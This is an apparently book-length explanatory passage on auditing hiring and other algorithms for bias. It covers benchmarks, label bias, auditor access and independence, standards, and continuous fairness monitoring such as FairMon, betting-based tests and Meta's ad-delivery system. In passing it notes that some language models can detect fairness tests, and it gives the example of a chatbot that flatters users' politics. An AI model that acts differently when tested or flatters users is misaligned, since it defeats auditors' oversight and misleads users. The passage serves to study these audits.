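A benchmark lets testers compare many models on the same prepared cases. Unlike a matched-pair test, it can include real differences between groups in education and experience. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) used US population statistics to generate 60,800 résumés in five occupations, then had eight models score them.

They divided the indirect effect of race or sex on a score into two parts:

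indirect effect = effect through qualifications + effect through names and addresses

Suppose two models both score Black applicants 2 points lower than white applicants on average. In the first, the entire gap comes from differences in experience. In the second, qualifications raise Black applicants' scores by 1 point, and names and addresses lower them by 3. An employer may be able to defend the first gap as job-related but would struggle to defend the second. Yu and colleagues found five patterns of discrimination that the overall gaps did not reveal.

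What the method can detect depends on what the data contain. Yu and colleagues chose surnames by race, but first names only by sex and age. If a model penalised distinctively Black first names, the signal that Kline and colleagues used, this benchmark would therefore show no racial gap from those names. The method also requires a judgement about which signals count as qualifications. Years of experience count as a qualification here, even if earlier discrimination kept some people from gaining that experience.

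### Accurate predictions of the wrong outcome

An auditor can also compare a system's decisions with what later happened. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants could do a job, and a system advances 54 of the capable men and 28 of the capable women. It has missed 10% of the capable men and 30% of the capable women. Employers can seldom calculate these rates because they never see how the people they rejected would have performed, and lenders seldom can because they never see whether the people they refused would have repaid.

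Hospitals often have better data, since they keep records on patients whether or not an algorithm selects them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used such records to examine a commercial algorithm that scored patients for a programme offering extra care. The programme automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. The researchers had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

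The algorithm had learned to predict the cost of a patient's care, which its makers treated as a stand-in for illness.

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Actual cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and white patients with the same score later had about the same health care costs, so the algorithm would have passed an audit of its accuracy on the stated target. But the Black patients were sicker. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm correctly predicted this lower spending, so it scored them too low for their needs.

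Other standard checks would also have missed the bias. Race was not an input, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the threshold, so the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule to these selection rates would have wrongly suspected bias against white patients. Black patients were sicker on average, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing patients by health would have raised their share of those above the threshold to 46.5%.

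The researchers then trained new models on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which revisits the case, calls the problem label bias, because the label a model learns from is a distorted measure of what its users care about. Checking for it may not require a huge data set. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared possible targets using records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

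A hiring model can have the same flaw. If it learns to identify people who resemble current staff, an auditor can confirm that it does so accurately for every group without knowing whether those people would do the job well. An accuracy check is of little use until someone has examined whether the model's target is a fair measure of good work.

Inspecting how a model reaches its decisions is harder. Ferrara proposes calculating how much each feature contributed to each person's score, then training a second model to predict the person's group from only those contributions. If it predicts better than chance, the contributions differ between groups, even if the first model's selection rates are equal. This could expose biases that cancel each other out, but it could also flag a legitimate requirement. If men in the applicant pool have more experience than women, and the model rewards experience,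 that feature will contribute differently to men's and women's scores.

### What documents can reveal

Document review is often the only method open to people without access to a system or its data. Gerchick and colleagues' review of New York's published audits, for example, exposed defects in the audits but could not establish how the tools had treated anyone.

Vendors' claims about fairness need similar scrutiny. In 2020, Raghavan and colleagues examined such claims by vendors of hiring assessments. Barach describes the evidence they found as limited and hard to compare between vendors. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) adds that the vendors' claims often did not match any technically defensible definition of fairness.

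Documents can also help an auditor choose the right test. An auditor who read in a specification that the health algorithm predicted costs could have asked whether costs measured illness equally well for Black and white patients, but answering that question required the patients' medical records.

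## The auditor's access, independence and standards

An auditor's choice of test method depends on access, which the vendor or the deployer usually controls.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by what the auditor can see. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and read the outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal workings, including its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). "Outside-the-box" access covers the surrounding material, such as source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. For a bias audit, it helps to have a separate category for outcome logs, which are records of what the system decided about real people.

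| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether changing a name or other signal changes the output | Selection rates among real applicants, and results for cases nobody submitted |
| Outcome logs | Selection rates and impact ratios for each job and stage | Why a gap arose |
| Model and training data | What the model predicts and which inputs it uses | What employers do with its output |
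| Documents and staff | Who made which design choices, and what the vendor already knew | Whether the system behaves as described |

To answer some questions, an auditor needs two kinds of access at once. Bommasani and colleagues had applicants' game results as well as pymetrics' recommendations, so they could calculate how every applicant would have fared in every position. Each applicant would have been recommended by at least one model, including those pymetrics had not recommended for any job they applied for. But the researchers could not see how pymetrics had developed its models, so they could not tell whether it had passed over a less discriminatory alternative (an equally useful model with a smaller disparity).

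### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that queries can reveal a fault but can't show that there is none, because nobody can try every possible input. A test that changes only names, for example, leaves every other cue on a résumé untested. Queries also don't show which part of a system caused a fault. If a hiring product combines a keyword filter, a model and a cut-off score, the auditor may see only that an application failed.

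Access to a model's internals can provide stronger evidence that a bias is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. An auditor could train a second program to predict from the chatbot's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal. If the program does no better than chance, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could use the same method to check a résumé screener for racial bias, but a positive result would prove less, because a model may encode an applicant's race without using it.

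Much of the paper's other evidence concerns attacks that make chatbots produce harmful content, where one rare failure matters. Adverse impact is a pattern across many ordinary applicants, so a bias auditor may learn more from outcome logs than from the model's parameters. Three of the paper's authors also worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from wider access.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the system. Access to training data alone isn't enough, they argue, because developers can build models that differ in fairness from the same data. Knowing the training procedure can expose a bad design choice, such as Facebook's ranking formula, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" and so spread emotional content more widely. But auditors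 can see what the system does only by examining the finished model. Cen and Alur compare querying it to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component.

Supporters of query-based audits also cite trade secrets, privacy and cost. Queries reveal neither the vendor's code nor the personal data used in training, and an auditor can repeat the same test cheaply after the vendor changes the model. The law often protects these interests. Under California's privacy statute, for instance, the risk-assessment provisions do not require a business to divulge trade secrets.

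The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and they would add access where an audit needs it. But they go too far in claiming that query results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. An employer's settings can change the results, and some language models can detect fairness tests.

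Casper and colleagues answer the objections about secrecy with safeguards from other fields. A vendor can let auditors run analyses remotely without copying the model, or let them develop a test on a mock model and mock data before running it on the real ones. Auditors can also work on the vendor's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites, under contracts that penalize leaks. These arrangements cost money, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that making remote access both flexible and secure is still an open problem.

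The trade-secret objection is much weaker for outcome logs, because an auditor can calculate an impact ratio from each applicant's job, group and result without knowing how the model works. Privacy is the more serious concern with these logs. The Dutch student finance audit addressed it by using group totals from the statistics office.

### Who chooses, pays and can silence the auditor

The label on an audit is a poor guide to its independence because papers define the labels differently. Cen and Alur call an auditor "external" if the audited organisation hires it from outside. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, use the word only for auditors with no contract with that organisation, and call the hired firm "internal". *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses "second-party audits" for work by paid contractors such as the big accountancy firms. Who selected the auditor,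 who paid it and who could stop publication are better guides to its independence.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites cases from other industries in which auditors were compromised because the audited company selected, paid or employed them, and in which companies used non-disclosure agreements to conceal the findings. These arrangements can affect even an honest auditor, which may lose next year's contract if it gives its client a failing result, or may miss a problem because it agreed to a narrow set of questions.

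HireVue, which sells hiring assessments, commissioned an audit from the consulting firm ORCAA and defined the audit's scope. HireVue later announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, but Birhane and colleagues note that it did so only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Critics also accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis.

The two studies of pymetrics had very different terms. The company paid for the first, and people who worked there were among its co-authors. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* cites it as an example of a "collaborative audit", carried out by an outside team without safeguards against conflicts of interest. pymetrics supplied the data for the second study under an agreement that Bommasani and colleagues reproduce in full:

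- The researchers had to show pymetrics any paper 30 days before publication.
- pymetrics could require them to delete confidential information, which the agreement limits to written material that was clearly marked as confidential and not publicly available.
- It could delay publication for up to another 30 days to apply for a patent.
- If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problem and have the paper record its efforts.

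The agreement did not let pymetrics edit or veto any finding, and it required the company to allow enough disclosure about the data for the results to be reported completely and accurately.

The two studies examined different people, so payment need not explain their different results. The agreement also had weaknesses. Either side could end it with 30 days' notice, and the researchers could not share the data with anyone else, so other scholars can't easily check their work. The main weakness was that access depended on pymetrics volunteering. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from volunteering, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

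An audited party that controls the data can influence the result even when it pays the auditor nothing.

### How auditors work and how often audits change anything

Most auditing efforts publish neither their results nor their procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients, according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, which cites a 2022 survey of the field by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, *Who Audits the Auditors?*

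Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with examples of audits by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultants. They conclude that only some audits lead to accountability and that concrete consequences are fairly uncommon, but they do not calculate an overall rate. Academic audits of particular products and models focused on measurement. "Bias" or a variant appeared in 32.5% of their abstracts and "accountability" in 14%.

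Journalists' audits had the clearest effects. Investigations by the American news organisations ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement in which Facebook agreed to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements, and to the end of a liver-transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaigners often succeeded in court. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, won an order stopping Idaho from using an algorithm to cut support for people with developmental disabilities. Birhane and colleagues could seldom identify any effect of the consulting firms' audits.

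This comparison favours journalists and campaigners because the researchers picked prominent organisations whose successes were public. A consultant's confidential report might have led a company to withdraw a tool without anyone outside knowing. Academic work can also take years to have an effect. Still, the auditors in the successful cases all named a specific system and demanded a specific change. Birhane and colleagues think these choices matter more than whether the auditor was an insider or an outsider.

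### Meeting a standard without serving its purpose

A common standard is one possible remedy when auditors devise their own methods. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines how well one worked in American crime laboratories. The laboratories analyse mixed DNA samples with probabilistic genotyping software, which calculates how much more likely the DNA evidence is if a suspect contributed to the sample than if the suspect did not. A laboratory must test the software before using it on real cases, and a 2020 standard, ASB 018, describes what the tests should cover.

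Jin and colleagues compared five laboratory reports with the standard. All five could be read as compliant, yet all fell short of what the standard was meant to achieve:

- An analyst must estimate how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can distort the result. Two laboratories tested the software with the true number instead. In another laboratory's tests, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples.
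- The standard expects laboratories to test against criteria set in advance, but does not require them to write any down. One laboratory recorded false negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software had performed "as expected".
- The standard's main purpose is to establish which samples the software can't handle reliably. None of the laboratories used the failures they observed to rule out any type of sample.

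The wording of the standard made this possible. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, which they can do with very little testing.

The finding depends on Jin and colleagues' deliberate choice of the interpretation easiest to satisfy wherever the standard was ambiguous. An accrediting body might be stricter. Only one of the five reports claimed to comply, and three were older than the standard. Two of the authors often testify as experts in cases involving such software. But the older reports support the main criticism, because a standard that laboratories could meet before it existed did not require them to change much.

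Bias audits can fail in the same ways. An auditor who tests a vendor's scores but not the employer's cut-off has not tested the user's part in the process, just as the laboratories did not when they supplied the true number of contributors. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do each task, the minimum they must do and which steps must come first. For hiring, that could mean requiring the employer to write down the job, the cut-off and the disparity that would count as failure before the auditor sees any results.

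### Checking that a control exists

*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes algorithmic auditing as a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting and venture capital. The EU's Digital Services Act has given traditional auditors a large new market by requiring the biggest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) studied four reports from the first round of these audits. The platforms chose and paid their auditors. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

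The auditors followed a general assurance standard that uses techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure. These techniques suit a rule that works the same way every day, such as requiring two signatures on a payment, but are less suited to a recommendation system that keeps changing.

The law required platforms to let users change how content was recommended to them. On Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the option was available and easy to find. On YouTube, it also compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, but its report did not measure how much difference they made. KPMG acknowledged that it could not get enough evidence to determine whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the audit period.

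The law also bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. For Facebook, EY interpreted this standard as referring to the age users gave. For YouTube, EY reported that the platform distinguished minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but published neither a method nor an error rate.

KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted the limits of its evidence, while the other platforms received positive conclusions despite similar difficulties. If regulators treat these conclusions as comparable, they will penalise candour. However, Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more testing.

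Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also create simulated users and observe what the platform shows them. To check the ban on profiling minors, an auditor could run teenage and adult accounts with the same interests and count the personalised advertisements each receives. This would test what the platform's control does in practice. But Solarova and colleagues would conclude that the platform is profiling minors if the teenage accounts do not receive significantly fewer personalised advertisements than the adult accounts. With only a few accounts, the test could not detect even a real difference, so almost any platform would fail.

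A standard therefore has to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption, which places the burden of proof on one side. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, the data were compatible with any impact ratio from about 0.59 to 1.09. With those data, an auditor who presumes that a system is fair unless the data show a ratio below 0.8 would pass it, while an auditor who presumes the opposite would fail it.

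### What a management-system certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. This system consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal checks and reviews that govern the AI the organisation builds or uses. A certificate indicates that an outside certification body examined the system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the requirements.

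The certificate does not establish that any particular model is fair. The standard requires organisations to assess how their AI could affect individuals and groups, but it sets no maximum disparity. An employer whose software has an impact ratio of 0.5 could hold a valid certificate if it had assessed the risk, assigned someone to manage it and kept the required records. A vendor's certificate also does not cover the cut-off scores its customers choose. A certificate can still help an auditor, because a certified organisation is more likely to have records to examine and someone responsible for them.

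Conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act is closer to product approval, since it concerns a particular high-risk system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists hiring among the areas that notified bodies evaluate. These are independent organisations that EU countries designate to check a system's documentation, risk management and testing. But the Act as adopted in 2024 lets vendors of hiring systems assess their own conformity, so the declaration that accompanies a hiring tool may rest entirely on the vendor's own work.

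### Safeguards for access and independence

*Auditor-chosen samples.* The employer should give the auditor a complete list of jobs and periods, and the auditor should choose which to examine. Suppose 10 of an employer's 200 jobs have a serious disparity. An auditor who picks 40 jobs at random has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the 10, but nobody can calculate that chance if the employer picks the 40.

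The auditor and the company should agree on publication rights before anyone knows the results. The pymetrics agreement is a usable model because it sets a fixed review period and defines confidential information narrowly. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* would require at least a restricted public version of every audit, which would make it harder for a company to commission several audits and publish only the most favorable one.

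*Accreditation.* The same paper calls for standard training and a code of ethics. In American financial auditing, a public board also oversees the auditors. Accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors, but EY and KPMG were already established professional firms when they produced the reports that Solarova and colleagues criticise. Accreditation also needs to come with rules on auditors' financial incentives, such as a ban on selling other services to an audited client, legal liability for false assurance, or selection of the auditor by a government body.

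A regulator with the legal power to demand outcome logs does not depend on a vendor's goodwill. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, which can cover many employers. They also propose that legislators consider a rule for hiring software similar to the one in the Digital Services Act, which already requires the largest online platforms to give researchers access to data.

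## Monitoring a system continuously after deployment

An audit describes the period its data came from, so even an independent auditor with full access may report accurately on a system that has since changed. Drift is a change in the people assessed, the system or its use that makes an earlier measurement out of date. A recession can change who applies for a job. An employer can raise its cut-off score, a vendor can release a new version, and recruiters can start relying on scores they used to ignore. New York's law requires an audit less than a year old, but any of these changes can happen the week after an audit.

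### How far disparities move

In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, although Galdón-Clavell found no record of a retrained model or a deliberate effort to close it. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to about 9%, perhaps because more people were competing for each vacancy. When both rates fall, the gap in percentage points shrinks even if women's relative chances stay the same, so the ratio is a better guide. If there were about as many women as men, the women's rate was roughly 0.69 times the men's in 2017 and 0.87 times in 2022. Under the four-fifths rule, the agency would have been flagged in 2017 but not in 2022. Galdón-Clavell could not tell from the totals whether the agency had become fairer.

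Disparities can also grow. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used records of 1.74 million operations on US military veterans. They trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital or develop pneumonia within 30 days, then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The models followed the design of an established surgical risk calculator but were built for the study, so no doctor relied on their predictions.

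Without updates, the difference in accuracy between female and male patients grew in all three models. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients, but the decline was steeper for Black patients.

Hospitals that maintain such models usually monitor overall performance and update a model when it declines. Davis and colleagues simulated this with a program that recalibrated each model when its predicted risks stopped matching patients' outcomes. The updates returned the accuracy gap between the sexes to near its original size in the readmission model and limited its growth in the mortality model. They made no difference to that gap in the pneumonia model, nor did they close the racial gap that had opened there. Men made up 91% of the patients, so an update that suits the whole population mostly suits men, which is a reason to measure performance for each group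 again after every update.

The choice of measure also affects whether a model appears to be getting fairer. In the original pneumonia model, the predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women. This narrowed the gap in reliability between the sexes, while the gap in accuracy widened. Someone who tracked only reliability would have concluded that the model was becoming fairer.

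### What to log and when to act

Continuous monitoring means repeatedly measuring a system's outcomes by group while it is in use, with set thresholds for action. The employer should start with a log that records, for each applicant, the date, job, stage, software version, cut-off, score, software recommendation and recruiter's decision. The version and cut-off let an investigator match a change in the impact ratio to the event that may have caused it. The employer should keep group membership in a separate file that recruiters can't open.

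The employer then has to choose a time window. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring software that can calculate rates over a system's whole history or over a sliding window, such as the last 30 days. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply each month, and for a year, half of each group advances. Then a new version of the system cuts the women's rate to 35%. A month later, the impact ratio over the whole history is still 0.98, while the ratio for the latest month is 0.70.

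The short window reacts faster but produces more false alarms. If each group has 100 applicants a month and every applicant has a 50% chance of success, the ratio would still fall below 0.8 for one group or the other in about one month in eight. FairMon can reduce this noise by moving a group's rate towards an expected value when there is little data. If the expected rate is 0.5 and is given the weight of 20 applicants, a group with one success in four gets a rate of (1 + 10) / (4 + 20) = 0.46 instead of 0.25. But this adjustment also hides real disparities against small groups, so the employer should check the raw counts too.

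FairMon issues a warning as soon as the difference between two groups' rates passes a chosen limit. Baumeister and colleagues do not discuss who must respond to it. In medicine, *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists whether and when to pause a tool that has become less fair as an unsolved problem. An employer therefore has to make its own rule, preferably before the first warning. To be effective, the rule needs a deadline and a person with the authority to pause the system. For example, it might require a named manager to check the data within five working days, and to stop using the software for that job after 30 days unless someone has explained or removed the disparity.

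### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Selection rates are available on the day of the decision, but error rates can take years. Baumeister and colleagues demonstrate FairMon on records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Their measure compares how often the tool gave a high-risk rating to people in each group who later reoffended. Establishing who had reoffended required following each person for two years, so a warning based on this measure concerns decisions made two years earlier. Selection rates can serve as an early signal, and error rates can be used later to check whether it was misleading.

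An employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them, so tracking only staff performance can make a system look better as it becomes more biased. For example, if a new version starts to apply a higher standard to women than to men, the women it still selects will tend to perform better than those selected before.

One remedy is to let a random sample of rejected applicants through, as Bana suggested after the pymetrics study, and give them extra weight when estimating suitability. Suppose the software rejects 400 women and the employer interviews 20 of them, chosen at random. If eight are suitable, each stands for 20 rejected women, so an estimated 160 of the 400 are suitable. With so few interviews, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 250. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) shows that a fairness test remains valid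 with such weights, provided the auditor knows how likely each type of person was to enter the data. The weights make the test slower, and they can't help if some people had no chance of entering the data.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

If an employer runs a standard significance test every month, false alarms build up over time just as they do across jobs. With a fair system, the chance that none of twelve independent tests at the 5% level gives a false alarm is 0.95¹² = 0.54, so the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Over five years it is 95%. An employer that tests 20 jobs a month will average about 12 false alarms a year, and its staff will soon learn to ignore alarms.

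Using a stricter threshold for each test keeps false alarms from accumulating, but it makes real disparities much harder to detect. Chugg and colleagues examined a correction that starts at 2.5% and halves the threshold with every test, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5% however many tests follow. By the twelfth month, though, the threshold is about 0.001%, and only a very large disparity would meet it.

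### A running score

Chugg and colleagues replace the separate tests with one running score. They explain it as the wealth of a gambler who bets that the system is unfair. The score starts at 1. The monitor pairs the next man's result with the next woman's, setting *a* to 1 if the man advanced and 0 if he did not, and *b* in the same way for the woman. It then multiplies the score by:

1 + λ(*a* − *b*)

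The number λ is the size of the bet. If λ is 0.2, the score rises by 20% when only the man advances, falls by 20% when only the woman advances, and otherwise stays the same.

If men and women have equal chances, the gains and losses balance and the expected score stays at 1 however long the monitoring lasts. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The monitor therefore raises an alarm at 20, so the chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life is at most 5%, even if someone checks the score after every pair.

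Suppose the true selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. Only the man advances in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of pairs, and only the woman in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. The average growth in the logarithm of the score is:

0.3 × ln(1.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.010

So the score grows by about 1% a pair. It has to cover a distance of ln(20) ≈ 3.0, which takes roughly 300 pairs.

Individual runs vary a lot around that figure. By a standard approximation, the employer would need about 440 pairs for an 80% chance of an alarm, compared with 385 people per group for the single test described earlier. That is a small increase in exchange for being able to check at any time. The comparison somewhat favors the score, because 0.2 happens to be the best value of λ for these rates and the bet can detect only a disadvantage to women.

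A fixed λ also has a serious weakness when a system drifts. If both groups have a selection rate of 0.5, a score with λ at 0.2 typically shrinks by about 1% per pair. After 1,200 fair pairs, it would be about 0.000005. If the women's rate then fell to 0.4, the score would need about 1,500 more pairs to reach 20. Chugg and colleagues avoid this by choosing a new λ before each pair, based on the results so far. λ starts at zero and stays between −0.5 and 0.5. While the system is fair, λ stays small and the score remains near 1. λ can also become negative, which lets the score rise when men are the disadvantaged group. Chugg and colleagues prove that the test will eventually raise an alarm if a gap opens and stays open, but this guarantee does not cover a gap that closes again.

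In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, the running score maintained its guaranteed false-alarm rate and almost always detected unfair models sooner than corrected repeated tests did. Uncorrected tests were occasionally faster, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. The score still outperformed the corrected tests in a trial where the researchers switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps.

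Given enough data, this test will flag even a trivial difference, so an employer may want to set a tolerance, ε. The monitor keeps one score for each direction, multiplying one by 1 + λ(*a* − *b* − ε) and the other by 1 + λ(*b* − *a* − ε), and raises an alarm when either reaches 40. The threshold is doubled because two scores give two chances of a false alarm. A tolerance makes detection much slower when the true gap is close to it. With rates of 0.5 and 0.4, a tolerance of 0.05 and a λ of 0.1, an alarm takes about 1,450 pairs.

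An employer monitoring 20 jobs can keep the chance of any false alarm across them at 5% by raising the threshold for each job from 20 to 400. Because the score grows by multiplication, this only doubles the typical wait in the first example, to about 600 pairs. Small groups are a harder problem. If a job attracts ten applicants a month from a protected group, 300 pairs take two and a half years to accumulate.

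An alarm shows that selection rates differ, but not why. The monitor pairs people by arrival time rather than by qualifications, so someone still has to investigate the cause.

### Newer methods

A score that never reaches 20 does not prove that a system is fair. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) proposes a test that can clear a system as well as flag it. After each query, the test compares how well the data fit a gap within the tolerance with how well they fit a larger gap. It stops when one fits much better than the other, or when the auditor runs out of queries.

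In experiments on models that predict incomes, the test had a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a limit of 4,000 queries. When the true gap in selection rates between men and women was 17 points, the test flagged the model in all 20 runs, after about 190 queries on average. When the gap was 9 points, it needed about 2,350 queries, and a quarter of the runs were inconclusive. For a gap of 7.5 points in the share of high earners that the model correctly identified, 80% of the runs were inconclusive.

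Access to the model's internal scores, rather than only its yes-or-no decisions, reduced the number of queries from 2,350 to about 700, but it did not help with the 7.5-point gap. Unlike the running score, this test has no proven limit on false alarms, because Pitsiorlas and colleagues chose practical values for its stopping thresholds.

Other researchers are making monitors easier to write and run. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) describes monitors that take the deployed system as given instead of changing its design. FairMon lets users write a fairness condition in a form close to its mathematical definition, which shortened one part of the COMPAS monitor from 30 lines to 13.

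Baumeister and colleagues also ran FairMon on a public EU database in which large platforms must report their content-moderation decisions. Throughout December 2025, software made over 90% of the Google Play Store's decisions about Italian and English content. For German content, the share often dropped below 80% on weekdays and approached 100% at weekends. A monthly average would have concealed this pattern, which does not establish that anyone suffered discrimination. The analysis does show that outsiders can monitor a company without its cooperation when the law makes it publish individual decisions. Employers have no comparable duty to publish individual hiring decisions.

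### Meta's monitoring of housing adverts

Facebook provides a rare public example of continuous monitoring with binding targets. In June 2022 the US Justice Department alleged that Facebook's owner, Meta, discriminated in housing advertising, in part by using algorithms that relied on protected characteristics to choose which users would see an advert. Under the settlement, described on the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum available, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

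The system compares two audiences. The eligible audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's targeting choices and have seen any advert on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience consists of the eligible users who see this particular advert. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the measure:

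variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|

The sum covers either men and women or four racial groups. The shares are of impressions, the times an advert appears on a screen. If the eligible audience is half men and half women but the actual audience is 40% men and 60% women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move 10% of the advert's impressions from women to men. Meta uses the sex that users report and estimates race from surnames and postcodes with the BISG method.

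While an advert runs, the system repeatedly measures the advert's variance and adjusts the advertiser's bids for particular users to bring the two audiences closer together. This automatic adjustment removes the delay between an alarm and a correction.

The targets, which rose in stages, set the share of housing adverts that must have a variance of no more than 10%, and the share that must have one of no more than 5%. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the outside reviewer Guidehouse, covers May to August 2024. The table compares it with Guidehouse's report on the first period, for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions.

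| Variance | First target | First result | 2024 target | 2024 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and its results improved. Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's figures exactly, but they used totals that Meta supplied, so the match confirms the arithmetic but not the underlying data. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on invented data and found that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone a race. It concluded that neither this sensitivity nor its five other observations affected Meta's compliance.

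Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test adverts and received no information about costs. According to the Justice Department, Meta had to give the reviewer any information needed to verify the agreed measures, and the court could settle disputes. The gaps in those measures are a larger problem than the limits on Guidehouse's review.

The variance figures count how many times an advert is shown, not how many people see it. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a summary of Imana and colleagues' research for the advocacy group Upturn, gives an extreme example. If 100 men each see an advert once and one woman sees it 100 times, the measured variance between the sexes is zero.

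The targets also give every advert the same weight. Suppose Meta runs 92 housing adverts with 1,000 impressions each and eight with a million each. It could meet the 91.7% target by correcting only the 92 small ones, which account for about 1% of impressions. The targets also don't require Meta to maintain the total number of impressions, so it could reduce variance by showing an advert to fewer men without showing it to more women.

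These weaknesses are in the terms of the settlement, and they don't show that Meta exploited them. Imana and colleagues bought pairs of identical adverts and ran one of each pair with the system and one without. The system reduced variance, but the adverts it controlled reached fewer people for the same money. An alternative that split the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost. The reduction in variance is weak evidence that more people learned about housing they would otherwise have missed.

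Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, which the settlement's targets do not cover. The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer, the latest from October 2024 and revised that December. Neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced what happened when the oversight period ended, so it is unclear whether the system still operates in the same form or whether anyone outside Meta checks it.

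### Post-market monitoring under the EU's AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to monitor them throughout their lifetime. Providers must have a plan for collecting, documenting and analysing data on a system's performance. The EU has postponed this duty for these systems until December 2027.

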